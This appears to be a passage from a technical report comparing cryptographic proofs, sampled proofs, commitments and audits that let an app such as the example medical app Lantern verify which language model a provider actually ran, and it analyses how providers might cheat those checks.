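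FlashProve is fast partly because Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 4 percent of its parameters for each token, and the prover skips the rest. A model that used all 400 billion parameters for every token would need roughly 25 times as much arithmetic. FlashProve doesn't support models that use all their parameters for every token, including many open models and perhaps some closed ones.

### A cheaper check when the weights are public

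Merbaum and colleagues show how much easier the problem becomes when a provider doesn't need to hide the model's weights. Their system, Maverick, is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name. The server runs an open model as usual and sends the client the result of each matrix multiplication. The client checks these results and computes the smaller steps between them itself.

The standard Freivalds check saves no work here, because the model multiplies each weight matrix by a single list of numbers, and combining the rows of the matrix would take as much work as the multiplication itself. The team therefore encodes each weight matrix once, in advance, with an error-correcting code. The code spreads a single wrong number over many positions, so the client can catch it by checking a few positions at random. Anyone can verify the encoded matrices, since the weights are public.

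Using this method, a laptop without a graphics card generated 7 to 15 verified tokens per second with Llama 4, and a desktop with a consumer graphics card generated 24 to 33. A 200-token reply would take 13 to 29 seconds on the laptop. The server does almost no extra work. These tests used a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, 20 times as fast as the one assumed for FlashProve's download. A slower connection would lengthen the wait.

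An app that uses an open model should therefore consider a system like this before FlashProve. Such a system can't be used with a closed model, because the client needs the encoded weights and sees the model's intermediate results. Much of FlashProve's overhead comes from keeping the weights and intermediate results secret and fitting the evidence into an 18.8 MB file.

### Which tokens the proof covers

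Under FlashProve's default policy, each proof covers one token and shows that it was the integer model's top choice after a given stretch of text. That is enough for an app that asks Heron to sort messages into "urgent" and "routine", if each label is a single token. For a 200-token reply, Lantern would need 200 proofs totaling 3.8 GB. One H100 would take 33 minutes to generate them, even in batches.

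An optional policy checks every token of a finished reply in one proof. Ticong reports that the researchers measured no difference in speed. This makes sense because the model computes scores at every position when it reads the text, and the proof already covers that work. But the policy applies a looser standard and accepts some tokens that weren't the top choice.

How much this weakens the check depends on how far below the top choice a token may fall. Suppose that after "The dose is", Heron gives "5" a probability of 90 percent, "five" 9 percent and "50" 0.01 percent. A rule that accepts anything above 1 percent would allow "five" and reject "50". But many positions in a longer reply have two or more reasonable continuations. If 50 positions had two acceptable tokens each, about a million billion different replies would pass, and the provider could pick the one that suited it best.

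A close relative of Heron would also produce mostly tokens to which Heron assigns high probability. For this reason, API-TAIL, the statistical audit that scores replies with the advertised model, often failed to detect the previous release of a model. FlashProve improves on API-TAIL because the client can trust the scores and the provider can prove them for a closed model. But a similar model can still pass if the rule is too lenient, even when the scores are accurate.

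The client has to handle two other cases itself. FlashProve doesn't check whether the provider drew its random choices fairly. Solberg also notes that a reply cut short still passes as a shorter reply, so Lantern would have to require a stop token.

### Why ordinary replies fail the exact check

The researchers also scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point serving, and none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. They didn't generate full cryptographic proofs for these replies, but each reply would have failed under an exact standard.

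An honest provider should expect this, even though it might look like evidence of substitution. On two sets of text from Wikipedia, the integer model's top choice differed from that of the original 16-bit model at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions. The compression to 4 bits probably accounts for some of the difference, and the whole-number arithmetic for the rest. When two tokens have almost equal scores, such as "Give" and "Administer" at the start of an instruction, a tiny change in the arithmetic can reverse their order.

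Small differences add up over a whole reply. If the models agreed at 93.2 percent of positions and the disagreements were independent, they would match completely on fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies. Among 192 such replies, we would expect about 0.2 complete matches. The real disagreement rate may be lower, because a model is often more certain about text it wrote itself than about Wikipedia. But longer replies and any randomness in the choice of tokens give the models more chances to disagree.

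A provider that secretly used another model would also fail the exact check almost every time, so a failure doesn't help Lantern tell honest providers from dishonest ones. Lantern would withhold every long answer if it required exact matches while the provider served Heron in floating point.

The exact check becomes useful when the provider serves the integer model itself, because an honest reply then always matches. Heron's users would then get a slightly different model from the one its developer tested. Solberg points out that FlashProve measured how often the integer model agrees with the original but ran no benchmark of real tasks. His own integer models lost less than two percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. That is encouraging, but he used different models and a different conversion. Lantern's developer should test the integer version of Heron on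 medical questions before putting it on the approved list.

### What Lean proves and what the client runs

The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, and that its verifier accepts honest proofs. Lean checks every logical step, so errors in the reasoning are very unlikely to remain. Lean also confirms that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers.

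Lantern would use the fast C++ verifier, which Ticong says the team optimised with help from Claude. It agrees with the slow verifier on the test proofs, but this is weaker evidence than a theorem, because an attacker will look for a proof that nobody thought to test. Suppose the C++ code left out the rule that a remainder after division by 16 must be less than 16. Both verifiers would still accept every honest proof. They would disagree only on a dishonest one containing something like 222 = 16·12 + 30, and if the tests included no such proof, nobody would notice the bug.

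Even a correct theorem may not prove what its users assume. It could cover one token of a reply or the whole reply, and Lean can't check which one Lantern needs. Somebody has to read the formal statements and compare them with the paper and the code. The team provides an interactive viewer to help.

Dalal describes a similar effort in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. His company, Succinct, had designed VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems. The design rests on thirty pages of new arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed. Dalal used Claude to formalise the main theorems in Lean and found strong evidence that they follow from their assumptions. He still doesn't consider this a substitute for thorough peer review. Reviewers can question the assumptions, which a proof in Lean takes as given.

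FlashProve's prover is not formally verified, but its bugs mainly threaten the provider. The soundness theorem holds whatever program generates the proof, so a faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement. It could fail to produce valid proofs or leak the weights, for instance by reusing random coefficients.

Researchers have found serious flaws in proof systems that were already in use. Lantern's developer should therefore be able to update the verifier quickly and should keep the proofs for important answers, so that a corrected verifier can check them again. Storing a thousand proofs takes about 19 GB.

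## Sable: proving every token of the reply

FlashProve's default proof covers a single token, and its looser check of a whole reply leaves the provider some choice over which tokens to send and where to stop. Sable, which MoonMath.ai released in November 2026, removes that choice with a proof that covers every token of the reply, the random draws behind them and the point where the reply ends. Solberg designed Sable for open models, so this example assumes that Heron is open and that its provider serves Sable's integer version of it.

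### Only one reply can pass

Once Lantern has fixed its prompt, nonce and settings, only one reply can pass the check. At temperature zero, every token must be the one with the highest score. If two tokens tie, the provider must use the one with the lower number in the vocabulary. Without this rule, the provider could choose either.

At higher temperatures, Sable turns the scores into whole-number weights, with 4,096 for the top token. Suppose that after "The dose is" only three tokens have a weight above zero. Sable lays their weights end to end, in order of token number:

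| Token | Weight | Range |
|---|---|---|
| "5" | 4,096 | 0 to 4,095 |
| "five" | 1,024 | 4,096 to 5,119 |
| "about" | 512 | 5,120 to 5,631 |

It then hashes the seed together with the token's position in the reply to get a number u below 2³⁰, and scales u to the total weight of 5,632:

w = ⌊u · 5,632 / 2³⁰⌋

If u is eight tenths of 2³⁰, w is 4,505, which falls in the range of "five". The provider has to send "five", even though "5" is four times as likely, because it can't produce a valid proof for any other token. Because of the rounding, a token less than about 1/8,000 as likely as the top one gets a weight of zero and never appears.

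The seed depends on Lantern's nonce, so the provider can't generate many replies and prove only the one it likes. In Solberg's main test, proving took 50 times as long as running the model, so a provider free to choose the seed could generate 40 replies in less time than it takes to prove one. Solberg acknowledges that even with a fixed seed, the provider can still refuse requests selectively.

A customer could misuse the nonce too. Anyone can run an open model, so a customer could try thousands of nonces at home, find one that produces a reply with an absurd dose, and then request a genuine proof of that reply. A court that saw the proof would know that Heron gives this answer for this nonce, but not how often it gives similar answers.

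A check of the tokens alone would accept a reply that the provider had cut short, so Sable requires the reply to end with a stop token or reach the maximum length. It also forbids stop tokens before the end. Otherwise, a provider could let Heron continue past the end of its answer, and Heron might generate a made-up next question from the nurse and a reply to it.

### Why one pass covers the whole reply

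A model generates a reply one token at a time, but the prover already has the finished text. It can run the prompt and reply through the model together, because the scores at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. It then proves that each token of the reply is the right choice given the scores at the previous position. A prompt of 3,897 tokens with a reply of 200 needs 4,096 positions, because the last token has no next token to prove.

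For this reason, the time needed depends on the total length of the text and hardly at all on how much of it is reply. Solberg's benchmark used prompts of random tokens followed by only 16 generated tokens. A test with ordinary text from Wikipedia took the same time, so the random prompts probably don't distort the results.

### How long the user waits

The main test used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and one RTX PRO 6000, an NVIDIA GPU with 96 GB of memory. For 4,096 tokens, the proof was 134.8 MiB, about seven times the size of a FlashProve proof. The table shows the total waiting time, assuming a 50-megabit connection and one processor core to check the proof. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, like the one in FlashProve's tests.

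| Step | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the proof | 92.5 s | 397.5 s | 84.7 s |
| Downloading it | 22.6 s | 58.0 s | 17.8 s |
| Verifying | 18.8 s | 40.2 s | 20.2 s |
| Total | 134 s | 496 s | 123 s |

The nurse would wait more than two minutes after Heron finishes its answer. Her question is much shorter than 4,096 tokens, so its proof should take less time, but some of the work, such as opening the committed weights, doesn't shrink with the prompt. FlashProve takes less time, 83 seconds in total for a request proved alone, and its model has about twelve times as many parameters, but that proof covers only one token after a prompt of 1,024.

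The 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at 2.50 dollars per GPU-hour. Producing it takes 50 times as long as running the integer model in Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running an ordinary 8-bit version in SGLang, a popular serving program. The second ratio is more useful to a provider, which would compare proving time with the speed of the software it already uses.

Putting four 4,096-token conversations into one proof reduces the cost to 4.4 cents per conversation. However, the verifier needs all four prompts and replies, so a provider that combined different customers' requests would show one hospital's questions to another. The discount is therefore available only to a customer with several requests of its own or an auditor entitled to read them all.

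### What exact arithmetic costs in accuracy

The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same top token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a set of Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, was 8.3 percent higher. FlashProve's integer model agreed with its original at over 90 percent of positions, but the two systems used different models.

Solberg traces about a third of the loss to the queries and keys, which Sable rounds to 8 bits. A model's attention mechanism compares these numbers to determine which earlier tokens matter. For two newer models, he adjusted how each group of attention heads divides the available precision between queries and keys. This removed 53 percent of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23 percent for Qwen3-32B, without making the proofs larger or slower.

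Both Qwen3 models then scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Many of the changed tokens are probably harmless swaps between near-synonyms. But the 86.3 percent figure comes from Qwen2.5, which didn't get the adjustment, so the Qwen3 scores don't measure how much ability it lost.

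### Why the proofs suit open models and auditors

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, because they reveal encoded weights without the random coefficients that FlashProve adds to mask them. Sable's largest columns hold about 8.4 million weights, and each proof reveals 612 encoded values from every column, so about 19,000 proofs are enough to calculate all the weights. If a closed model answered a million requests a day, its customers could pool their proofs and reconstruct it in half an hour.

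A second problem with closed models is that outsiders can't check the range of the committed weights. Sable's soundness depends on every weight being between −127 and 127, because weights outside that range could make the arithmetic wrap around and let false results pass. With an open model, anyone can confirm the range by repeating the conversion, which took less than four minutes on one GPU for Qwen2.5-32B. A mismatched commitment doesn't necessarily mean someone cheated, because different hardware can occasionally round a tie differently. With a closed model, only the provider could do the conversion and make the commitment. A one-time proof of the range would solve this, but Solberg has not built one.

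If the weights are open, an auditor may not need a proof. The GPU in Solberg's tests can rerun the 4,096 tokens in about two seconds, which is faster than checking the proof. The integer model always gives the same result, so a single different token would expose a substitution. Sable is more useful to someone without a large GPU or a copy of the weights, which take up about 33 GB, and to someone who has to settle a dispute years later. For live chat with an open model, the Maverick method, in which the client checks the matrix products itself, is much faster.

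An auditor should also consider how well Sable's proof system has been tested. Solberg calculates that each attempt to pass a false statement succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻¹⁰³. One step of his analysis combines published theorems in a way that no single one covers, although he finds a wide margin there. Sable does its arithmetic modulo a 31-bit prime, which makes the prover fast but leaves little room before numbers wrap around. During development, a randomised search found false values that the equations would have accepted, and Solberg added a rule to exclude them. Anthropic's team checked FlashProve's protocol in Lean, but nobody has yet done this for Sable.

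### Recursion: proving that a proof was checked

A phone shouldn't have to download 135 MiB to check one answer. The usual solution is recursion, in which the provider checks the large proof itself and proves that it did so:

1. The provider generates the large proof.
2. It runs the verifier on that proof.
3. It generates a second proof, for the statement "the verifier accepted a proof for this commitment, this prompt and this reply".
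4. It sends Lantern only the second proof.

This works because the verifier is a program, and running it takes far less computation than running Heron. The second proof can therefore be much smaller, and the provider can repeat the process to shrink it further. If the last proof is zero-knowledge, Lantern never receives the opened weights, so recursion could also make Sable safe for closed models.

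Much of the work in Sable's verifier is hashing, which is awkward to express as equations because a 32-bit word doesn't fit in a 31-bit field. Solberg first cut the hash steps for a 4,096-token proof from 17.8 million to 4.2 million, then built the part of the recursive proof that covers hashing. At the speed he measured, that part would take about 5.5 seconds. He estimates that the whole first layer of recursion would add roughly 10 percent to the proving time.

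Sable still needs equations for the verifier's other arithmetic, a program that turns a run of the verifier into those equations, and the zero-knowledge layers. Even when complete, recursion would shorten the nurse's wait by less than a third, because it would save most of the 41 seconds of downloading and checking but none of the 92.5 seconds of proving.

### What systems with small proofs have achieved

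zkLLM, a system from 2024, already produced short proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, in under 15 minutes per run. Sable needs 40 to 64 times less proving time per parameter and token, and it specifies the integer model exactly, which zkLLM did not. But two newer systems produce small proofs of the kind a phone might one day receive.

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies recursion to DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. Its system, ZK-DeepSeek, splits each calculation into small segments, proves them separately, and merges the proofs in pairs until one remains. Every proof, whether it covered a short segment or an entire matrix product, was 32 to 36 KB and took about a third of a second to check, which a phone could handle easily.

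Wang tested components of the model separately, each with 24 tokens, and did not prove a complete pass or a reply. Proving one matrix product took 204,138 seconds, more than two days, and the attention mechanism in each layer needs eleven such products. The prover ran on a CPU, and Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster.

About 95 percent of those two days went into the part of the proof that concerns the weights. Wang proposes to generate this part once and reuse it, but it depends on a random multiplier. A provider that knew the multiplier in advance could choose errors that cancel out, as it could with the numbers 3 and 8 in the example of Freivalds' check. The paper doesn't explain how the system would prevent this.

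*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), by a different researcher with the same surname, proves each layer of a model separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, much as AEX links the chunks of a streamed reply. The proofs hide the weights, and the paper reports that they total about 83 KB for 12 layers, compared with 126 KB for zkLLM. Despite their small size, the proofs for all 12 layers took 41 seconds to check on a single thread, or 4 seconds on 12 threads. The 22 milliseconds that the paper highlights is the time to check one part of one layer.

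Those layers were also small. NanoZK's measurements stop at a width of 256, meaning 256 numbers per token, while the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, has a width of 768. Wang projects that the check would take about 6 minutes on one thread at that width.

| System | Model in the tests | Proof size | Time to check | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 134.8 MiB | 19 s | A whole reply |
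| ZK-DeepSeek | Components of DeepSeek-V3 | 32–36 KB | 0.3–0.4 s | One component, for 24 tokens |
| NanoZK | 12 layers, width up to 256 | about 83 KB | 41 s | One pass through the model |

NanoZK's proof covers the computation only up to the model's scores, so the client would have to choose each token itself and then request another proof for the next one. A 200-token reply would take 200 rounds.

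Sable's proofs are also likely to remain reliable as evidence for longer than NanoZK's. NanoZK relies on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, whereas Sable relies on hash functions, for which no comparable attack is known. Someone with such a computer could forge a NanoZK proof and claim that it was decades old. A hospital that has to keep evidence for that long might accept Sable's larger proofs, or store a dated record of NanoZK's smaller ones in a public log.

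## Checking a random sample of the computation

Proving the whole computation behind a reply, as Sable does, takes at least 50 times as much computing as running the model. A provider could instead prove a few randomly chosen pieces. If the provider had secretly run a cheaper model, most of the intermediate values would be wrong, so checking even a small sample would probably reveal the substitution.

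FlashProve-Next, an unreviewed preprint from November 2026, applies this idea to closed models. Song is an independent researcher who took no part in the FlashProve paper, so despite its name, FlashProve-Next is not a follow-up by Anthropic.

### From recorded values to a sampled proof

Suppose Heron is a closed model with a hidden system prompt. The provider runs it in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and the serving software records what goes into and comes out of each matrix multiplication and attention step. The rest happens after the reply has ended:

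1. The provider puts the recorded values into a hash tree, which fixes them.
2. A hash of the tree's root, the request and the full reply determines which pieces of the computation to check.
3. The prover recalculates each chosen piece from its recorded inputs and the committed weights.
4. It proves, without revealing any of these values, that the recorded outputs are close enough to the recalculated ones. It does the same for a random selection of the token choices.
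5. Lantern checks the proof against the model's published identifier.

The provider can't correct only the chosen pieces, because any change to the tree also changes which pieces are chosen. It can't keep two versions of a value either, since the output of one piece and the input of the next are the same entry in the tree. The hash is more likely to select pieces that need more computing.

The provider has to make two changes to its serving software, although Song describes it as unmodified. It has to use more precise arithmetic for some sums and for the final scores, which reduced speed by 1.2 to 2.7 percent in a test with a small model. It also has to adopt Song's rule for drawing tokens, which reduced speed by another 3.8 to 7.2 percent. These changes are still much less disruptive than serving an integer version of Heron.

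### What the commitment covers

The published identifier covers more than the weights. In outline:

identifier = hash(random salt, weights in proof format, weights as served, configuration)

The configuration includes the hidden prompts, the templates that arrange messages, the sampling parameters and a secret key. The key and the nonces determine the random draws, so the provider can't choose tokens freely. If the provider adds "prefer the sponsor's brand" to the system prompt, the configuration no longer matches and the proof fails.

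FlashProve's commitment works for only a limited number of proofs because each one reveals some of the encoded weights. Song's proofs check those values internally without revealing them to the client, so one commitment works for any number of replies. However, the provider has to publish a one-time setup proof that the commitment is well formed. For Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, the setup proof took an hour to generate, is 353 MB, and takes about a minute to check. A new system prompt doesn't require a new commitment to the weights, but the current version still requires a new setup proof.

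### Allowing for rounding

Even an honestly computed floating-point result rarely equals the exact one. Storing a number in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can change it by up to about 1 part in 256. Between 512 and 1,024, for instance, the format can represent only multiples of 4, so 999 becomes 1,000. The check has to accept such errors but reject the larger ones that substituting a cheaper model would cause.

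Song's proof calculates a separate error limit for every result from the size of the numbers that went into it. A limit set at a fixed percentage of the answer could reject honest work. Suppose a piece of the computation adds two intermediate results, 1,000 and −999, after storing them in bfloat16. Rounding turns −999 into −1,000, so an honest provider gets 0 when the exact answer is 1, an error of 100 percent. The provider commits to the rounding rules in advance, and a public cap stops it from choosing very loose ones.

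The pieces also have to be small, because possible rounding errors multiply as they pass through several steps. For a whole layer of Qwen3-0.6B, the error limit was more than 10⁸⁷ times as large as the layer's own contribution, so any output would have passed. Checking each multiplication separately, from the inputs the machine actually used, avoids this.

Song tested the limits on 392,928 pieces of honest computation from two small models and found no false alarms. But when a standard setting in PyTorch, the software that ran the models, was on, three quarters of the tested results from two types of multiplication in Qwen3-0.6B were outside the limits, by a factor of up to 31. An honest provider could easily fail the check until it found the setting and turned it off.

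Cheating produced much larger errors. When Song compressed the same model's weights to 4 bits, every compressed multiplication failed the check, with errors typically hundreds of times the limit. They all failed with simulated 8-bit compression too.

A provider can cheat by skipping a layer and recording zeros as its inputs. The checks pass because any weights multiplied by zero give zero. Skipping every second layer this way saved 38 percent of the computing, but only 0.011 percent of the work counted as bad. To catch this, Song traces each sampled piece back through up to three earlier steps and counts it as bad if any of them fails. The preprint gives two figures for the bad share after this change, 98.7 percent and 38 percent. At 38 percent the provider would pass, because that is below the default threshold.

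### How many samples are enough

If a fraction σ of the work is bad and the check draws k random samples, the chance of hitting at least one bad piece is:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half the work is bad, each sample has a 1/2 chance of missing the bad work, so seven samples all miss it with probability 1/128. Checking seven samples therefore detects the provider's bad work 99.2 percent of the time. The table gives the chance of detection in a single attempt.

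| Share of work that is bad | 7 samples | 51 samples | 105 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 52% | 99.5% | 99.998% |
| 1% | 7% | 40% | 65% |

A hash chooses the samples, and the provider can compute that hash in private. If the choice includes a bad piece, the provider can change the random salt in the tree's root and get a new choice. Seven samples would be plenty if the provider had only one attempt, but with retries it would need only about 128 attempts to avoid every bad piece.

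Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts over the lifetime of the service, which is more than 18 billion billion. At 105 samples, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most:

2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

That is about one in two trillion. The check needs 105 samples from each of three pools, which cover reading the input, generating the reply and choosing the tokens. If all the samples came from a single pool, a provider could use another model for the entire reply to a long prompt and stay far below the threshold. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens and a reply of 500, generation is only about 5 percent of the work.

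Lantern can reduce the number of samples by supplying the random seed itself. It must receive and store the provider's commitment before releasing the seed. The provider can no longer retry in private, so Song uses 51 samples per pool in this mode, with a less strict target. The proof is less useful to a court, as with any check in which the client picks the random numbers.

### What the threshold allows

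The guarantee applies only when the bad share of a pool reaches the threshold, 50 percent by default, and the rules allow any smaller share. A provider with 10 percent bad work would pass a 105-sample check about once in 64,000 attempts, and since each attempt takes only a few hashes, it could probably pass within minutes.

The provider could therefore replace 99 tokens of a 200-token reply to the nurse and still get a valid proof. Changing "5 ml" to "50 ml" would take only one. A router can't exploit this allowance, because the proof covers the exact text and the router can't make a new proof.

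Lantern could require a threshold of 10 percent. The proof would then need 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much work, and the provider could still replace 19 of the 200 tokens. Catching a single replaced token under the same assumptions would take more than 14,000 samples from a 200-token reply. Checking every token, as Sable does, would be simpler.

Song accepts this because the design targets providers that want to save money. If a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, almost all of the work for that request is bad, and a provider that has already run Heron saves nothing by replacing a few tokens. The argument is reasonable for ordinary substitution, but it doesn't cover a provider paid to promote a product.

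A provider can also skip some computing and stay within the limits. In long texts, a model gives most earlier words very little attention, and ignoring them changes the result by less than a rounding error. A provider that knew exactly which words to ignore could save 12 to 15 percent of the computing at 4,096 tokens and more than half at 32,768. Recording one extra value per attention step reduces these savings by roughly a third to a half. Users would probably notice no difference. A more worrying method replaces the model's record of the prompt with zeros above a certain layer. Song estimates that this could save about 70 percent of the work of reading a prompt while only about 4 percent counts as bad, but treats the method as out of scope. Nobody has measured how it affects the replies.

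### What Song has demonstrated

Song has generated proofs of complete replies for two small models. The table includes preparation in the proving time.

| Version | Model | Samples | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12 s |
| Newer, with an outside seed | Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | 570 s | 8 MiB | 11 s |
| Newer, development test | Qwen3-4B | 6 | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7 s |

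The first proof covered 152 tokens, but the user would have seen only ten of them. The rest were the system prompt, the question and hidden reasoning. This run traced pieces back one step instead of the three the design calls for. The two versions also ran on different GPUs, so the improvement isn't all due to better software. In the Qwen3-4B test, only two of the six samples examined token choices, and two samples would have a one-in-four chance of missing a provider that had replaced half the tokens.

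In a separate test on Qwen3-0.6B with 12 samples, Song's verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 attacks, including using 4-bit weights, skipping layers and altering the system prompt.

Even with sampling, proving a reply with the newer version takes about 103 times as long as generating it, compared with 72 times for FlashProve. The ratio would be higher against a busy server that handles many requests at once. It should fall for larger models, because the prover only has to work on the weights it samples. Song calculates that the part of the proof that opens the weights would be only about four times as large for a model with 70 billion parameters as for Qwen3-0.6B, but this is an estimate, and no one has tested a full reply at that size.

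Two figures in the preprint's abstract come from tests of components. A proof for Qwen3-30B took 1.49 seconds, but it revealed the sampled weights and didn't connect the computation to the text the user received. The verifier took 10.1 milliseconds to check a circuit with 64 rows. The newer version also lacks a complete argument that its proofs hide the weights.

Recording the values also slows the service. The first recorder cut speed by 53 to 85 percent. A later one cut it by 1 to 13 percent on Qwen3-4B, depending on text length and the number of users.

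*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies a similar approach to a larger model. According to Song, its system proved 5 of the 163 blocks of Llama-2-70B in 1,259 seconds. The system always proves the input and output blocks, so only three of the five were random. If a provider had falsified half of the other 161 blocks, checking three at random would catch it seven times in eight, but if it had falsified only one, the chance would be about 2 percent. The system doesn't hide the weights, and it proves a whole-number version of the model.

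### Committing to every reply and opening a few

In a commit-and-audit protocol, most replies might never need a proof. The provider sends a short commitment with every reply and keeps its records for a while. A client that wants to audit a reply asks the provider to open parts of the commitment.

The provider must commit before it learns which replies the client will audit, so that it can't treat those replies differently. Liu (2026), in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, points out that a provider can send a recognisable test question to the advertised model and everyone else's questions to a substitute.

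CommitLLM, from LambdaClass and the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, does this for open models. Its main tool is a variant of Freivalds' check that prepares the expensive part in advance. Take four weights, with 3 and 1 in the first row and 5 and 2 in the second. The input (2, 4) gives the output (26, 10). The auditor picks two secret numbers, say 3 and 8, and combines each row once:

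3·3 + 1·8 = 17 and 5·3 + 2·8 = 31

From then on, it can check any output with two short sums:

2·17 + 4·31 = 158

26·3 + 10·8 = 158

If the provider reported (26, 11), the second sum would be 166. But if it knew the secret numbers, it could report (34, 7), which also gives 158. So Lantern can't ship one set of secret numbers inside its app, where the provider could read them. Each copy of the app would have to process all of Heron's weights itself, or Lantern's developer could run the audits on its own server. *Seal, Then Sample* notes that a commitment to secret weights isn't enough for this kind of check, because the auditor has to combine the actual weights.

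According to LambdaClass' *CommitLLM*, the protocol slows generation by 12 to 14 percent, excluding the time needed to finalise the commitment, which currently also delays the service. For Llama 70B, a routine audit of ten layers takes the verifier 1.3 milliseconds per token, and a full audit of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. The model has 80 layers, so a routine audit would usually miss a change to just one of them.

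The verifier checks the large matrix products exactly but attention only approximately, because GPUs don't reproduce attention exactly. In tests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, more than 99.8 percent of the recalculated 8-bit values were within one step of the originals, and the worst were off by 8 or 9 steps. These tests measured how much an honest provider's values differ, but not how much a dishonest provider could change while staying within the same margin.

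The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026, accepted at the security conference SaTML) opens even less of the computation. It treats a model as layers of neurons, where each neuron computes one value from the previous layer. The auditor picks a random output neuron and checks its value against its inputs and the committed weights. It then picks one of those inputs and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt. Checking isolated neurons worked badly because the values of two different models often differ only in the later layers.

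The provider's extra computing time falls from minutes to milliseconds, but the evidence is somewhat larger than a conventional proof and reveals some of the weights. In tests with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, checking any of the tested paths detected a substituted model. Three kinds of forged records also failed the check on every one of the millions of paths tested.

The protocol is much weaker against a provider that changes very little. If the provider falsifies one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding it, and the auditor would need about 2,800 paths for a 50% chance. Anchuri and colleagues say that more sophisticated changes to a language model's output could make detection very unlikely, and they leave full protection for such models as an open problem.

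They also describe a protocol for two competing servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers disagree, the client compares their records halfway through, then halfway through the part where they diverge, and so on. For a million steps, the client needs about 20 comparisons to find the first disputed step, which it can check for itself. Both servers' arithmetic must give identical results for this to work. Song cites one system whose reproducible arithmetic slowed a GPU by 58 to 98 percent.

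### Fingerprints that need the weights

TOPLOC, a method from 2025, records a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing and generating text. According to Song, the provider encodes the largest values from the last layer in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The fingerprint for a 200-token reply takes up about 1.8 KB, thousands of times less than a FlashProve proof.

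The auditor runs the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the model in one pass and compares the largest values, allowing for small differences between GPUs. This requires the model's weights and the complete prompt, including any hidden instructions. Fingerprints are therefore useful to a developer that licenses a closed model to several hosts, or to anyone who audits an open one. If Heron is closed, Lantern's users have neither its weights nor its system prompt, so they can't run this check themselves.

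A matching fingerprint doesn't show that Heron generated the reply. A provider could write the reply with a cheaper model and then run Heron over the finished text to get the right values. This is faster than generating the text with Heron. Auditors can counter this by also checking how the tokens were chosen. DiFR, a related method, does this by fixing the random seed in advance, and Song reports that it separates 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly.

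### When the check comes after the reply

Because proving every reply takes too much computing, Song's fallback is for the provider to commit to every reply but prove only about 1 percent of them. This would still roughly double the computing the service needs, and nearly every user would read a reply that nobody has checked.

Such audits quickly expose a provider that cheats regularly. Suppose a provider substitutes a tenth of its replies, and the audits check one reply in a hundred and always detect a substitute. Each reply then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the provider. The chance of exposure reaches 63 percent after 1,000 replies and 99.3 percent after 5,000. A service with a million requests a day handles 5,000 in about seven minutes.

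The penalty doesn't have to be large either. If the provider saves 0.2 cents per substituted reply and audits catch one in a hundred of them, a fine of more than 20 cents per caught reply makes cheating unprofitable. Losing a hospital's contract would cost the provider far more. Anchuri and colleagues also suggest paying only for replies that pass a check.

Random audits work best as a deterrent against an established provider that wants to save money over many replies. Like signed receipts, they do little against resellers that can reopen under another name. They also don't stop anyone willing to be caught for the sake of one false answer. An audit that fails an hour later doesn't help a nurse who has already measured 50 ml. Lantern could rely on random audits for summaries of meeting notes, but it should hold answers about doses until a check has passed.

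CommitLLM might be fast enough for that if Heron is open. At 10 milliseconds per token, a full check of a 200-token reply would take about two seconds, plus the time the provider needs to open and send its records.

Lantern shouldn't display "Written by Heron" on replies that it shows before an audit, because it hasn't verified that yet. It should store each commitment when the reply arrives and treat a provider's loss of its records as a failed audit. If a reply fails, Lantern should alert the person who read it and audit that provider's other recent replies before their records expire.

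## What a valid proof leaves open about the model's behaviour

Suppose the nurse asks how many millilitres of the syrup contain 250 mg, and Heron answers "50 ml" when the correct answer is 5 ml. The provider ran the approved weights on her exact question and sampled every token by the rules, so the proof is valid and Lantern displays the answer under "Written by Heron". A manipulative reply or instructions for making a poison would also pass the check if Heron generated them.

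A proof of inference establishes one equation:

f(W, x) = y

In the equation y = f(W, x), W stands for the committed weights, x for the prompt and settings, f for the model's computation, and y for the reply. Safety is a claim about many values of x, such as "f(W, x) is acceptable for every question a nurse could plausibly ask" or, more modestly, "fewer than one question in 100,000 gets an unacceptable reply". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody can establish the first claim by proving replies one at a time. Someone would also have to judge each reply, because the equation doesn't define "acceptable".

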